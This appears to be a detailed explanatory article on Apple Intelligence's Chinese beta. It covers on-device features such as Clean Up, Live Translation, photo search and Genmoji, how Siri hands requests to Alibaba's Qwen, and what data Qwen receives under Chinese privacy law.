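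爱范儿 found the summaries and key points about as good as those of most chatbots. It was more impressed by how easy the tools were to reach. They worked wherever the tester could enter text, including in WeChat and the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk, so the tester didn't have to copy a message into a separate chatbot.

Call summaries did better in 爱范儿's other test, which used a mock phone call between two people planning a weekend dinner. They considered hotpot and then Sichuan food, remembered that a friend doesn't eat spicy dishes, and chose a Cantonese restaurant below their office. The tester found that the summary made the useful information very clear despite the small talk and changes of plan.

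The call was a reasonable challenge, because a model that picked out every restaurant type would have listed two rejected options alongside the final choice. But the call was staged and its subject was simple. A real call might include background noise, people talking over each other or a strong regional accent, any of which could introduce errors into the transcript before it reaches the language model.

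Notification summaries were harder to judge on the first day because, 爱范儿 reported, they didn't work properly until the phone had finished building an index, which could take a day or two. Both tests used the first developer beta, so the final release may behave differently.

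## How do photo editing, translation and custom emoji work on the phone?

Clean Up, Live Translation, photo search and Genmoji mostly need different models from the one that edits text, but those models must also fit on the phone and run quickly. In the first tests of the Chinese beta, translation took less than a second, and Clean Up removed distant objects neatly but left blurred patches on grass and cobblestones. One test phone grew hot, and photo search needed up to two days of preparation.

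### How Clean Up removes an object

To remove a stranger from a holiday photo, the user circles the person in the Photos app. According to 爱范儿, three specialised models then divide the work, all of them on the phone:

1. The first identifies the object.
2. The second finds the object's edge, which determines the pixels to remove.
3. The third fills the gap with new background.

Finding the edge is difficult because a pixel on the boundary usually covers parts of two objects. Suppose a dark bicycle wheel has a brightness of 40 and the pale petal beside it has a brightness of 200. A pixel that is 40% wheel and 60% petal has a brightness of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 200 = 136. If Clean Up keeps that pixel, the petal gets a dark rim, but if it removes the pixel, the third model has to generate the missing bit of petal.

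APPSO tried almost exactly this case, removing a bicycle from beside some flowers. The bicycle disappeared, but the edges of the flowers looked unnatural. A mistake in the second or third step could have caused this.

The photo contains no information about what was behind the bicycle, so the third model has to make it up. Apple has not published how its model does this, but such models generally learn from many photos with parts missing, then use the surrounding pixels to fill the gap plausibly. Clear sky is easy because its colour changes slowly, so the pixels around the gap show fairly clearly what belongs inside it. Cobblestones are much harder because the model has to invent separate stones of the right size and line up the joints between them with those outside the gap. Many arrangements would look fine, but a model with too little capacity tends to produce something close to their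 average, which is a grey blur.

Resolution may be a second cause of blur. Image models often work at a fixed, fairly low resolution to save time and memory. Suppose the third model produces fills of 512 by 512 pixels. A distant walker might leave a gap of 400 by 400 pixels, which a fill would cover. A person close to the camera might leave a gap of 2,048 by 2,048, so the software would stretch each generated pixel over 16 pixels of the photo. The stretching would be hard to see in a sky, but it would wipe out blades of grass only a few pixels wide.

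爱范儿's hands-on test results fit both explanations. Clean Up worked very well when the object was far from the camera and had a clear outline against a simple background. The photo's file shrank by only about 0.2 MB, which the tester took as a sign that it lost little quality. File size is a weak measure of quality loss, though, because most of the file describes parts of the picture that Clean Up didn't touch. In a photo with large areas of grass and cobbled path, the tool left a blurred, very low-resolution patch that clashed with the sharp picture around it. That photo combined a large area with fine texture, so we can't tell from this test which of the two caused the blur.

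Clean Up has a mixed reputation outside China. BGR's *How To Use iOS's Powerful Clean Up Feature On iPhone* describes Apple's approach as conservative because the tool removes background distractions without altering the subject, whereas Samsung's AI can almost recreate a face. Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27* says early versions lagged far behind competitors, but that new Apple models greatly improved the tool in iOS 27.

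It is unclear whether the Chinese beta has those newer models. The Chinese release excludes the features Apple announced in June, but a better version of an existing tool might not count as one of them. Newer models also might not fix the blur. When 爱范儿 tested iOS 27 on a US iPhone in July, it found that pictures noticeably lost resolution after the new AI tools generated or edited them.

### Translating messages, calls and conversations

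Live Translation works in four places. Apple announced the first three in June 2025 and added the AirPods version later.

| Where | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Text | A translation of the user's message as they type, and of each reply |
| FaceTime | Speech | Translated captions, with the speaker's own voice still audible |
| Phone | Speech | A translation spoken aloud during the call |
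| AirPods | Speech from someone nearby | A translation spoken in the user's ear |

Translation is simplest in Messages, because the input is already text. In 爱范儿's example, a Chinese traveller in San Francisco receives an English message from a local guide and reads it in Chinese. The traveller's reply can appear in both languages. Users can also turn on automatic translation for a particular contact, such as a friend abroad.

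Translating speech takes more steps. Typically, a speech recognition model turns the sound into text, and a translation model then translates it. FaceTime can show the translation as captions, but for a phone call or AirPods, a third model has to read it aloud. Apple hasn't disclosed whether the Chinese version keeps these steps separate.

Mistakes in an early step carry through to the end. The Mandarin words for "four" (sì) and "ten" (shí) sound similar, especially in some southern accents. If the speech recogniser confuses them in a price, the translator will produce a fluent English sentence with the wrong price, and the listener will have no reason to doubt it.

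Word order limits how fast any translator can be. In the Chinese sentence 我昨天在北京买的那本书很有意思, "The book I bought in Beijing yesterday is very interesting," the word for "book" comes after "I yesterday in Beijing bought", so a translator has to wait for it before starting to speak English, or guess what the sentence is about.

爱范儿 measured a translation delay of less than a second in everyday conversation and judged the accuracy good enough to talk smoothly with a foreigner. The tester was pleasantly surprised and rated translation among the best features in the beta. 爱范儿 doesn't say when it started timing. If it started at the end of each sentence, a listener would still hear no translation during the four or five seconds it takes to say a long one. A doctor's appointment or a noisy restaurant would be a harder test than everyday conversation.

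The user has to download a language pack of about 2 GB before translating a language for the first time. The pack is more than twice the estimated size of the compressed language model that edits text, perhaps because it has to cover recognition and speech as well as translation. English, Japanese and Korean together would need around 6 GB, plus another 2 GB if Chinese requires its own pack.

Face-to-face translation should work without a connection, for instance on a plane or abroad without mobile data. Calls and most messages still need a network to reach the other person, though not for the translation.

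In June 2025, Apple listed Simplified Chinese for translation in Messages but not in phone and FaceTime calls, where it supported only one-on-one conversations in English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Apple has presumably added Chinese to calls since then, because translated calls would otherwise be of little use to most people in China.

### Searching for photos by description

In another example from 爱范儿, a user can type 毛毛在草地上 ("Maomao on the grass") into Photos and find pictures or videos of a pet called Maomao on a lawn. This search is hard because the photos have no captions and a general model can't identify which animal is Maomao.

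Apple hasn't explained how the Chinese version handles this, but photo search of this kind usually uses an index the phone builds in advance. An image model converts each photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents what the photo shows. A text model converts the search phrase into a list of the same length. Developers train the two models together on captioned pictures, so a photo and a good description of it get similar numbers.

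The following made-up example uses three numbers to show how strongly each item relates to dogs, grass and sofas. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and few have such a simple meaning.

| Item | Dog | Grass | Sofa | Match with the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: "dog on grass" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Photo of a dog on a lawn | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Photo of a dog on a sofa | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
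| Photo of an empty lawn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The phone calculates each match score by multiplying the search's numbers by the photo's, column by column, and adding up the results. For the dog on the lawn, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, so this photo comes first.

A neighbour's dog on the same lawn would also score about 0.96. The phone needs a name to tell the dogs apart, and Photos lets people label the pets it recognises. The phone can then rank only the photos labelled Maomao by how well they match "on the grass".

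Building the index takes much longer than searching it. Indexing 20,000 photos at one second each would take about five and a half hours, and phones usually run such jobs while they are charging and not in use. At 512 numbers per photo and two bytes per number, the finished index would take up only about 20 MB. A search then requires just one new embedding, for the phrase, and 20,000 quick comparisons.

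This delay affected the early tests. 爱范儿 warned that photo search, memory films and notification summaries might take one or two days to work properly after the update. Memory films probably depend on the index because the software has to find suitable pictures before arranging them into a film.

APPSO tested on the day the beta opened, could not find either feature in the Photos app, and asked readers whether they had managed to use them. The most likely reason is that indexing had not finished. Neither test therefore shows how well the search understands Chinese descriptions, which would need to be tested again after a few days of use.

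### Drawing a custom emoji

Genmoji, called 智绘表情 in China, creates a picture that behaves like an ordinary emoji. According to Apple, users can put it in a line of text, send it as a sticker or use it to react to a message.

Most current image generators use a method called diffusion, and Genmoji probably does too. During training, the developers add random noise to pictures and teach a model to predict that noise so that the software can subtract it. To draw something new, the software runs the process from pure noise. For "a panda wearing sunglasses", it would go through these steps:

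1. A text model converts the description into numbers.
2. The software fills a small canvas with random coloured dots.
3. The image model estimates which part of the pattern is noise, given that the picture should show a panda in sunglasses, and the software removes some of it.
4. The software repeats the third step, perhaps a few dozen times. Rough shapes appear first, then details such as the frame of the sunglasses.
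5. It removes the background so that the panda can sit in a line of text.

The starting dots are random, so the same description can produce a different panda each time. A user who dislikes the first one can ask for another.

Generating emoji suits a phone much better than generating large pictures. A 512-by-512 canvas has about 262,000 pixels, while a 12-megapixel photo has roughly 46 times as many. An emoji also has one subject, a cartoon style and no background, and small errors, such as slightly wrong paws on a panda, matter little at the size of a letter.

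Apple uses its servers to generate more elaborate images. 爱范儿 reported in July that the image model in Apple's newest generation runs in Apple's own data centres. Its later account implies that the Chinese release doesn't use Apple servers. If so, this may help explain why the release includes Genmoji but not Image Playground.

APPSO's tests show that Genmoji now accepts Chinese, which was not among its supported languages in June 2025. One prompt described a panda in glowing sunglasses drinking an iced Americano. Another described a computer monitor clutching its head and crying because someone had asked for ten rounds of changes. The second is harder because ten rounds of changes have no obvious visual form, so the model has to convey the idea through the monitor's distress. APPSO reported that the system produced emoji to match such descriptions, but it didn't describe any failures or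 time the process.

### Storage, heat and hardware

Running these features locally means that some of the resources they need come from the owner's phone instead of a company's data centre. Storage is the easiest to measure. 爱范儿 reported that the first beta was a 12 GB download, including the rest of the operating system. Abroad, Apple Intelligence requires about 7 GB of free space, and 凤凰网 advised Chinese users to leave some room while they waited for Apple's figure for China. If the Chinese version also needs 7 GB and language packs are extra, someone with two packs would need 11 GB, about 9% of a 128 GB iPhone.

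Heat is a more immediate problem. Nearly all the electricity a phone's chip uses turns into heat, and an iPhone has no fan to remove it. When the phone gets too hot, it slows the chip down, which could lengthen the delay in a long translated conversation. APPSO noticed its iPhone 16 Pro heating up on the first day of testing, when the phone was probably also indexing photos in the background, so ordinary use may produce less heat.

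The Photos app also crashed occasionally while APPSO was using Clean Up. The phone may have run short of memory, because the three Clean Up models have to fit alongside a full-size photo and iOS closes apps that use too much. An ordinary bug is just as plausible in a first beta. Apple may have fixed both the heat and the crashes in later builds.

The effect on battery life is harder to estimate. An iPhone 16 Pro's battery holds about 14 watt-hours. If live translation made the phone draw an extra 3 watts, a half-hour conversation would use an additional 1.5 watt-hours, or about 11% of a full charge. The 3 watts is an assumption, and the real figure could be much higher or lower.

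Local processing also means that a feature may work less well on older phones, because better models can require newer chips. 爱范儿 reported in July that Apple's newest on-device language models worked only on iPhones with the A19 Pro chip. The Chinese features also run on the iPhone 15 Pro, which has the older A17 Pro. Unless Apple has relaxed the requirement since July, that phone must be using an earlier or specially adapted model.

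Server-side features cost Apple money to run, and it intends to pass some of that cost on to users. According to 爱范儿, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, told investors that features relying on large cloud models, such as Siri AI and advanced photo editing, would come with a basic allowance, and that heavy users would have to pay for more. Apple has much less reason to ration Clean Up or Live Translation, because they run on the user's phone, and the user has already paid for the chip and pays for the electricity.

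## What happens when a request goes to Qwen?

When Siri can't answer a question, it asks the user for permission to send the question to Qwen. If the user agrees and has signed in, the answer appears on the same screen a few seconds later. Users can also choose Qwen themselves in Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. To order clothes or send a parcel, they have to continue in Alibaba's Qwen app. The ChatGPT option in other countries works much the same way but doesn't require an account.

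### A four-day trip to Jiuzhaigou

The most complete account of a single request comes from 爱范儿, whose tester asked Siri to plan four days in Jiuzhaigou the following month. Jiuzhaigou is a mountain valley in Sichuan, famous for its lakes. The request went through these steps:

1. Siri could not handle the request itself.
2. A pop-up asked whether the tester agreed to use Qwen and explained that this required signing in to a Qwen account.
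3. The tester agreed, and the request went to Qwen's server.
4. An answer appeared seven or eight seconds later.

According to 凤凰网, Apple announced that users can sign in through Apple instead of using an existing Qwen account. People normally sign in to a service like this once, so later requests should need only the user's permission.

The tester was satisfied with the speed but considered the plan a rough outline at best, because it covered hotels and sights very briefly. The same request in the Qwen app produced a much better result.

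The short wait may partly explain the thin plan. If the server needed one second to start and then wrote 60 tokens per second, it would produce 390 tokens in 7.5 seconds, or just under 100 for each day of the trip. That is enough to suggest an area to stay in and a few sights, but not to include bus times, ticket prices and a plan for bad weather. At the same speed, a plan four times as long would take 27 seconds, which is a long time to wait for Siri. Apple or Alibaba may therefore have instructed the model to keep its answers short.

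Two other explanations are plausible. The request from Siri may have gone to a smaller Qwen model than the one in the app. The app may also have looked things up online, which matters for a December trip to the mountains because opening hours and transport change with the season. Neither company has explained the difference. If Siri's plan matched the app's when Siri was asked for a longer, more detailed one, the cause would probably be an instruction to be brief.

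爱范儿 tried this comparison with one request, on the first beta, and didn't publish the app's answer next to Siri's. The test is reasonable evidence that the two routes can give different results, but it can't show how often they do.

### How Siri chooses what to pass on

Siri decides which requests to send to Qwen. If 爱范儿 is right that the Chinese release uses no Apple servers, Siri must make that decision on the phone. Apple hasn't explained how Siri decides, but the tests give some idea of which requests it sends.

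Whether Siri uses Qwen depends more on the knowledge a request needs than on its length. *实测苹果智能Beta* (徐, 2026), a hands-on report for the Yangtse Evening Post, describes telling Siri about sleeping badly and asking what might help. Siri used Qwen to answer this short, simple question, and Qwen gave general advice on sleep. In APPSO's test, Siri handled the long alarm request, which included a change of time and an added label, without Qwen because it required no outside knowledge.

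Other requests are hard because they require control of the phone. 爱范儿 found that Siri still couldn't carry out two tasks given in one sentence and became confused when the tester phrased things in a roundabout way. APPSO's tester successfully changed an alarm halfway through a request, but this is consistent with 爱范儿's finding because the request had only one task, setting an alarm.

Qwen could explain how to add a restaurant to the calendar and send the address to a friend, but no tester reported that it could operate Apple's Calendar or Messages. Operating those apps is a feature of Siri AI, which is not part of the Chinese release.

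Siri can make two kinds of mistake when it sorts requests. It can keep a question it should pass to Qwen and give the user a poor answer, or it can pass on a question it could have answered, in which case the user sees an unnecessary pop-up and their words leave the phone for no benefit. The published tests contain too few requests to estimate how often either mistake happens.

### If the user says no

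When 爱范儿's tester declined to use Qwen, Siri simply gave up on the question. It didn't offer a shorter plan from Apple's own model.

Giving no answer avoids the risk that a small model will produce a fluent but wrong itinerary. But a user who never accepts Qwen can use the assistant for alarms, settings and simple questions, and needs another app for everything else.

Someone without an internet connection would presumably be in the same position, since Qwen's part depends on a server.

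Refusing Qwen in Siri shouldn't affect Apple's editing tools, Clean Up or Live Translation, which by 爱范儿's account run on the phone.

### Other ways to reach Qwen

The software suggests using Qwen only in Siri. In Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, the user starts by choosing an option that uses Qwen.

| Route | How the user starts | What prompts the use of Qwen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Speak or type a request | Siri suggests it and the user agrees | A plan for four days in Jiuzhaigou |
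| Siri, with a file or picture | Ask about a photo, PDF or presentation | Probably the same as for other Siri requests | A question about a long report |
| Writing Tools | Choose Compose with Qwen and type an instruction | The user selects it | An invitation to an event |
| Visual Intelligence | Point the camera and choose Ask | The user selects it | The ingredients of a skincare product |

Users may have to give permission, as well as choose Compose, before Qwen starts writing. A short report by STAR Market Daily (科创板日报), which 新浪网 reposted as *国行苹果AI测试* (2026), describes a permission pop-up for difficult Siri questions and for generating text in Writing Tools. It doesn't mention one for Visual Intelligence.

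#### Photos, PDFs and presentations

Questions about files can combine long inputs with general knowledge, and a server model is better suited to both. If a user asks Siri whether the sales forecast in a 40-page PDF is realistic, the model has to find the forecast and the assumptions behind it, which may be on another page, then compare those assumptions with general knowledge about the market.

A user who wants a plain summary of a document may be able to choose whether to use Qwen, which matters most when the document is confidential. DoNews describes using Writing Tools to summarise an industry report of several thousand characters. If 爱范儿 is right about where Apple's tools run, selecting the text and tapping Summarise would keep the report on the phone. Asking Siri about the same report as a PDF would send the request to Qwen.

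The early articles say Siri can now answer questions about photos, PDFs and presentations, but they don't show a test with a long or badly scanned file. APPSO said it saw no hallucinations (invented facts) while trying the beta. It didn't report how many questions it asked or whether any involved documents, so this is weak evidence of accuracy.

#### Compose with Qwen

Compose gives users more control than Apple's fixed editing options because it accepts any instruction. In 徐's example, a user editing an event invitation can tell Qwen to keep the time and place, make the wording warmer, or cut the text to one short paragraph that is easy to forward.

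Unlike the "friendly" button, an instruction can therefore specify what to leave alone as well as what to change. In 爱范儿's test, Apple's tool made a message about a late proposal sound stiff. It would have been useful to try the same message in Compose, asking Qwen to sound like a colleague, keep the Friday deadline and avoid blame. None of the early tests ran both tools on the same message, so it isn't clear how much better Qwen writes in practice.

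爱范儿 and DoNews both reported that Compose can make images, but neither outlet timed the process or published a sample with its prompt, so the quality of the images is unknown.

### Ask, Translate and Search

Users open Visual Intelligence by holding down Camera Control, a button on the side of recent iPhones. 爱范儿 also lists the Action button and Control Centre, which are useful on the iPhone 15 Pro because it has no Camera Control.

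The testers disagree about which buttons appear next. DoNews describes Ask on the left, Translate in the middle and Search on the right, while 爱范儿 mentions only Ask on the left and Search on the right, calling them the two main options. Both were using the first beta. 爱范儿 may have left out Translate because it was describing only the "main" options, or the button may appear only when the camera detects foreign text. The two outlets agree on what Ask and Search do.

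Ask and Search can start from the same picture but produce different kinds of results. In 爱范儿's example of a skincare product, the user can use Ask to find out what the main ingredients are and what they do. A model that answers questions about pictures usually converts the picture into numbers, processes them along with the words of the question, and writes a new answer. It may read some ingredients off the label and add what it learned about them in training.

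Baidu's image search probably compares embeddings, as photo search does, but across a vast collection of existing web images instead of the user's own photos. It might return a shop's page for the same bottle.

If the label is blurred, Ask may name an ingredient that isn't in the product, and the answer will be worded as confidently as a correct one. Search may return a different product in a similar bottle, but the user can see the mismatch by comparing the pictures. For a medicine or an allergy, reading the label would be safer than relying on either button.

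Translate only converts the foreign text in view, while Ask can use that text to answer a question. On an English menu, Translate gives the names of the dishes in Chinese. Ask can pick out dishes without seafood, but only if the menu lists the seafood or the model learned the recipe in training.

Search is also more open to other companies. 爱范儿's tester found that the search options included Baidu, Dewu and even Guitar Wiz, an obscure app for looking up guitar chords.

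爱范儿 concluded that Apple probably has a standard interface that any developer can use to add visual search. The example of Guitar Wiz supports this conclusion, because Apple is unlikely to have negotiated a special agreement with such a small app. If so, Baidu's position is easier to challenge than Qwen's, because a shopping app could offer its own search results as soon as its developer adds support, while the testers didn't report any alternative to Qwen for Ask.

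### Which Qwen model answers?

Nobody outside Apple and Alibaba appears to know which versions of Qwen handle requests. 爱范儿 reported that Apple picks among several Qwen models according to the task and plans to keep updating them, but none of the coverage names a version. The Chinese phone licences list Tongyi Qianwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, but these are names for families of models, so they don't identify the versions either.

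Apple's short-lived August guide for Mac users didn't name a model either, as Baptista noted. In the same week, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which the company called its most capable model so far, but there is no evidence that Siri's requests go to it. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 800 times as many as Apple's three-billion-parameter model. Even at four bits each, its parameters would take up 1.2 terabytes, or 150 times the memory of an iPhone with 8 GB, so a model of that size has to run in a data centre.

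Using several models makes practical sense. A question about a photo needs a model that can process images, and Compose needs an image generator for pictures. For simple questions, a smaller model is cheaper and usually faster, so a company handling requests from millions of phones has a strong reason to save its largest model for the questions that need it.

Qwen's answers can also change without an iOS update. Alibaba could replace the model behind travel questions overnight, and the same phone would give a different plan for Jiuzhaigou the next morning. By contrast, the phone has to download a new version of Apple's on-device model.

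The date of a Qwen test therefore matters as much as the iOS version to anyone comparing reviews. 爱范儿's disappointing plan dates from early November. The December release could produce a better plan even if Apple changes nothing on the phone, or a worse one if heavy demand leads Alibaba to use a smaller model.

The evidence for all this comes from 爱范儿 alone. The account is plausible because providers regularly update server-side models, but neither company has published a list of models or promised to announce changes.

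### Continuing in the Qwen app

For tasks that need more than an answer, such as shopping, sending a parcel or planning a trip, users can move from Siri to the Qwen app. According to DoNews, the app connects to services including Alibaba's online marketplace Taobao, the courier SF Express (顺丰速运) and the transport company Hello (哈啰), known for its shared bicycles.

Tapping the Qwen logo on an answer opens the conversation in the Qwen app, according to 徐, so the user doesn't have to start again. 徐 gives the example of a viewer who likes a guest's clothes on a variety show. The viewer asks Siri about the brand, then opens the Qwen app, which looks for the same item on Taobao and similar sites so that the viewer can order it.

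徐's second example is a user who wants more than general advice about sleep. In the app, Qwen can consider the user's earlier sleep records, exercise and habits, if the app has that information. 徐 doesn't report whether any of it came from the iPhone.

财经网's *苹果智能Beta版上线，Siri支持跳转千问 APP 接着问* (2026) also reports that conversations carry over automatically and calls the experience smooth. But its description matches 徐's almost word for word, so the two articles probably share a source and count as one piece of evidence. The claim fits 爱范儿's October report that people who sign in with a Qwen account can see their earlier requests in the Qwen app.

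Trip planning can happen in Siri or in the Qwen app. 爱范儿's Jiuzhaigou plan appeared without opening another app, as did a Kunming plan it had described earlier. APPSO lists travel planning among the tasks that can move to the Qwen app. The most likely explanation is that Siri can show a written plan, while booking something or arranging transport requires the app's connected services.

TechNode (2026) reported the July promise that users could reach Qwen without switching between apps. In the beta, users can get a first answer this way, but making a purchase, which the promise didn't mention, requires switching apps.

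Once the Qwen app opens, Alibaba's software finds the product and deals with the shop, and Siri has no further part in the task. The user would have to resolve any error at that stage, such as an order for the wrong size of jacket, through the Qwen app or with the shop.

None of the reports describes an order from start to finish. They show that the phone can open the Qwen app with the conversation carried over, but not how reliably the app finds the right jacket or how many more taps the user needs before paying.

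### The ChatGPT option outside China

Apple first built this kind of connection for ChatGPT. MacRumors wrote in August that the Qwen setup for the Mac closely mirrored it, including the Compose option in Writing Tools and the way Siri hands over difficult requests. The iPhone beta follows the same pattern.

Users also reach the outside model in the same places. iDownloadBlog's *How to use ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone, iPad, and Mac* lists Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, and says ChatGPT is for requests that Apple's own tools can't handle. Apple says in its Mac user guide that Siri can use ChatGPT for certain requests with the user's permission.

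Siri normally asks before each use of ChatGPT, but users can avoid this by beginning a request with "Ask ChatGPT" or changing a setting, according to OpenAI's *Apple Intelligence* help page. The early Chinese tests don't mention an equivalent for Qwen. In 徐's account of the sleep question, Siri goes straight to Qwen with no pop-up, but a short news report could easily omit that step.

The clearest difference from ChatGPT is that users in China have to sign in before Qwen will answer any request. People can use ChatGPT through Siri without an account, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*. Connecting an account lets them save requests to their ChatGPT history and use whatever their plan includes.

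| | ChatGPT outside China | Qwen in China |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Siri, Writing Tools, Visual Intelligence | Siri, Writing Tools, Visual Intelligence |
| Whether it is optional | Yes | Yes |
| Whether Siri asks first | Yes, unless the user turns this off or says "Ask ChatGPT" | Yes in 爱范儿's test; no reported way to skip it |
| Whether it needs an account | No | Yes, through Qwen or Apple |
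| Where past requests appear | In ChatGPT, if the user has connected an account | In the Qwen app, after signing in with a Qwen account |

The sign-in requirement makes the first request slower. Someone in China who asks Siri for a travel plan and has never used Qwen must agree to use it and sign in before getting an answer, while someone abroad only has to agree to use ChatGPT. After that, the difference is small, and the account makes it easier to continue a conversation in the Qwen app.

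Qwen may also receive a wider range of requests than ChatGPT. If the Chinese release has no equivalent of Private Cloud Compute, some requests that Apple would handle on its own servers in the United States may go to Alibaba in China, or go unanswered if the user declines to send them.

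## What data does Qwen receive, and what can the user refuse?

Qwen receives whatever question, document, picture or writing instruction the user agrees to send. A user who refuses can still use Apple's own tools. Alibaba has promised not to train its models on these requests, but the promise doesn't cover how long it keeps them. Because users have to sign in, Alibaba can connect each request to an account. ChatGPT users in other countries can avoid having their requests linked to an account by not signing in.

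### Three separate choices

Before anything reaches Qwen, the user makes three choices.

| Choice | If the user agrees | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on Apple Intelligence | Apple's features become available | The phone has neither Apple's new features nor Qwen |
| Turn on Qwen and sign in | Qwen becomes available in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence | Apple's own features still work |
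| Approve a request | That request goes to Qwen | Siri leaves that question unanswered |

The user makes the second choice, according to the Alibaba statement in 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026). The commentator 王智远, who read both companies' announcements, wrote that one sign-in covers all three places where Qwen appears. Someone who wants Qwen in Siri but not in the camera may therefore have to avoid the Ask button rather than switch it off.

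For the third choice, Alibaba said, about Siri only, that the system asks for consent before it sends questions, documents or pictures to Qwen. 星島日報's *蘋果國行 iPhone AI 功能12月推出 阿里千問加入 Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported that all data transfers need consent. In Visual Intelligence, pressing Ask may count as giving consent.

On the Mac, the switch for Qwen was to be under Extensions in the "Apple Intelligence & Siri" settings, according to 凤凰网. The iPhone's switch is probably somewhere similar, though the early tests don't describe its settings screen. Turning Qwen off would stop new requests but wouldn't by itself delete anything Alibaba had already received.

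### What each request contains

Alibaba has confirmed that Siri can send Qwen a question along with documents and photos the user has chosen. The rest of this table is inferred from what a model needs to do each task.

| Request | What Qwen needs | What else it might receive |
|---|---|---|
| A question to Siri | The words of the question | Earlier questions and answers in the conversation |
| A question about a document | The question and the document's text | Pages that have nothing to do with the question |
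| A question about a photo | The question and the photo | People in the background; the time and place stored in the file |
| Ask in Visual Intelligence | The camera image and any question | Other things in view, such as a letter on the table |
| Compose with Qwen | The instruction | The existing draft, if the instruction refers to it |

A spoken question probably reaches Qwen as text, because Siri has to work out the words before it can decide whether to suggest Qwen.

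星島日報 lists multi-turn conversations among Qwen's abilities, and these require data from earlier turns. If a user asks for a travel plan for Kunming and then says "make the second day easier", Qwen needs the original plan to revise it. Either the phone sends the plan again or Alibaba's server has kept it.

Requests usually carry some technical information too. For ChatGPT, Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* lists the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and gives OpenAI only an approximate location. Chinese coverage of the Qwen announcements includes no such list, so it is unclear whether Alibaba sees the user's IP address.

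Alibaba said users decide which information to share. None of the reports suggests that Siri automatically adds calendar entries, contacts or messages to a Qwen request.

### What signing in reveals

A user can sign in with a Qwen account or through Apple. The Qwen account probably reveals more about the user, because Chinese apps commonly tie accounts to a mobile number, and Chinese carriers register numbers under the owner's legal name. The account may also hold earlier conversations from the Qwen app, so a question about sleep asked through Siri could be stored with months of other questions.

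Alibaba's phrase for the other option, 通过Apple登录, is the Chinese name of Apple's standard sign-in service for apps and websites. That service gives the company running the app or website an identifier that stays the same each time, and usually a name and email address. The user can edit the name and have Apple supply a forwarding address instead of the real one. If Qwen uses the standard service, Alibaba could still tell that different requests came from the same person but might not know who that person was. It could also ask for a phone number afterwards, as many Chinese apps do.

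星島日報 reported that users can decide whether to link a personal Qwen account. That seems to conflict with 爱范儿's test, in which the pop-up required a sign-in. The most likely explanation is that users must sign in but can use Apple's sign-in instead of a Qwen account.

### The promise not to train on requests

The clearest promise comes from Alibaba itself, which says it will not use requests or replies to train models. 星島日報 attributes the promise to Apple as well.

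爱范儿 reported that the two companies' arrangement also rules out using the requests for advertising or for tracking people's behaviour. This matters for Alibaba in particular because it runs some of China's largest shopping sites, and a question about a baby's rash, for example, would be useful to a company that sells nappies. The evidence for the ban on advertising and tracking is weaker than the evidence for the ban on training, because 爱范儿 doesn't quote the arrangement and the reports of Alibaba's own statement mention only training.

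王智远 thought the training promise was aimed at regulators as well as users.

#### Storage and official access

The reported promises don't limit how long requests can be kept, and a company can store a request for years without training on it. People who sign in with a Qwen account can find their earlier requests in the Qwen app, so Alibaba probably stores at least those requests. The phone could pass the history to the app itself, but that seems unlikely for an account that works on several devices.

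The promises don't cover access by the authorities either. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies lawfully seek data for a criminal investigation or national security. A promise about training doesn't change that duty. The main protection for text that stays on the phone is that Alibaba never receives it and so can't hand it over.

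It is also unclear whether the promise still applies once a user taps through to the Qwen app. The conversation carries over, but later messages go directly to an Alibaba app with its own privacy terms. A cautious user would assume that the promise covers only what they send through Siri, Writing Tools or Visual Intelligence.

#### Can anyone check?

An outsider can check what leaves the phone more easily than what Alibaba does with it. Apple offers a log of the requests a phone sends to Apple's AI servers and to extensions such as ChatGPT. The user has to turn it on under "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" in the phone's privacy settings, and can then export it as a file. Apple's description of the log is not specific to China, and the early tests didn't try it. If the log works in China and includes requests to Qwen, it could show whether the phone summarises documents without sending them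 elsewhere.

Whether requests are used to train Qwen is much harder to check. A researcher could invent a village festival, mention it in hundreds of requests through Siri and ask the next year's version of Qwen about it. If Qwen could describe the festival, that would be strong evidence that the promise not to train on requests had been broken, but a failure would show little, because a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it. A proper check would require an auditor or regulator with access to Alibaba's records.

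### The Mac guide that Apple withdrew

Before the announcement, Apple had put some of these terms in a guide for Mac users, 在 Mac 上配合 Apple 智能使用千问 ("Use Qwen with Apple Intelligence on Mac"), which appeared on its Chinese website on 8 August 2026. Baptista reported that users had to activate the extension and sign in to a Qwen account, and that Alibaba could not use what they sent to train or improve its models.

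"Improve" could cover more than "train". For example, an engineer could read a thousand bad travel plans and rewrite the instructions that Qwen follows, which would improve the service without training a model. The guide's wording might have ruled this out, but Alibaba's October promise might not.

The guide applied to macOS 26.6 or later. 爱范儿 copied out its eligibility rules, which required users to meet any one of three conditions, the same three as in the later iPhone rules. 凤凰网 instead reported that users had to meet all the conditions on place of purchase, account region and location. 爱范儿's version is more convincing because it reproduces the guide's list and agrees with the iPhone rules.

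Apple removed the guide less than a day after posting it, according to MacRumors. According to TechNode's *Apple says mainland China has not launched Qwen integration* (2026), Apple customer service then told Chinese media that it had received no notice of a new project and that the feature had not launched. Apple may have published the page too early. Most of the guide agrees with the October announcements, but the announcements added the option of signing in through Apple. The guide is therefore good evidence of the terms Apple had planned in August, but weaker evidence of the terms that apply to an iPhone in December.

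### What Chinese privacy law requires

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, adds duties that don't depend on either company's promises. It applies to information about an identifiable person, so it would cover a question linked to a Qwen account. These are the most relevant duties:

- **Notice.** A company must tell people who is using their information, for what purpose, which types it uses and how long it will keep them.
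- **Consent.** Where a company relies on consent, people must give it knowingly and voluntarily, and must be able to withdraw it easily.
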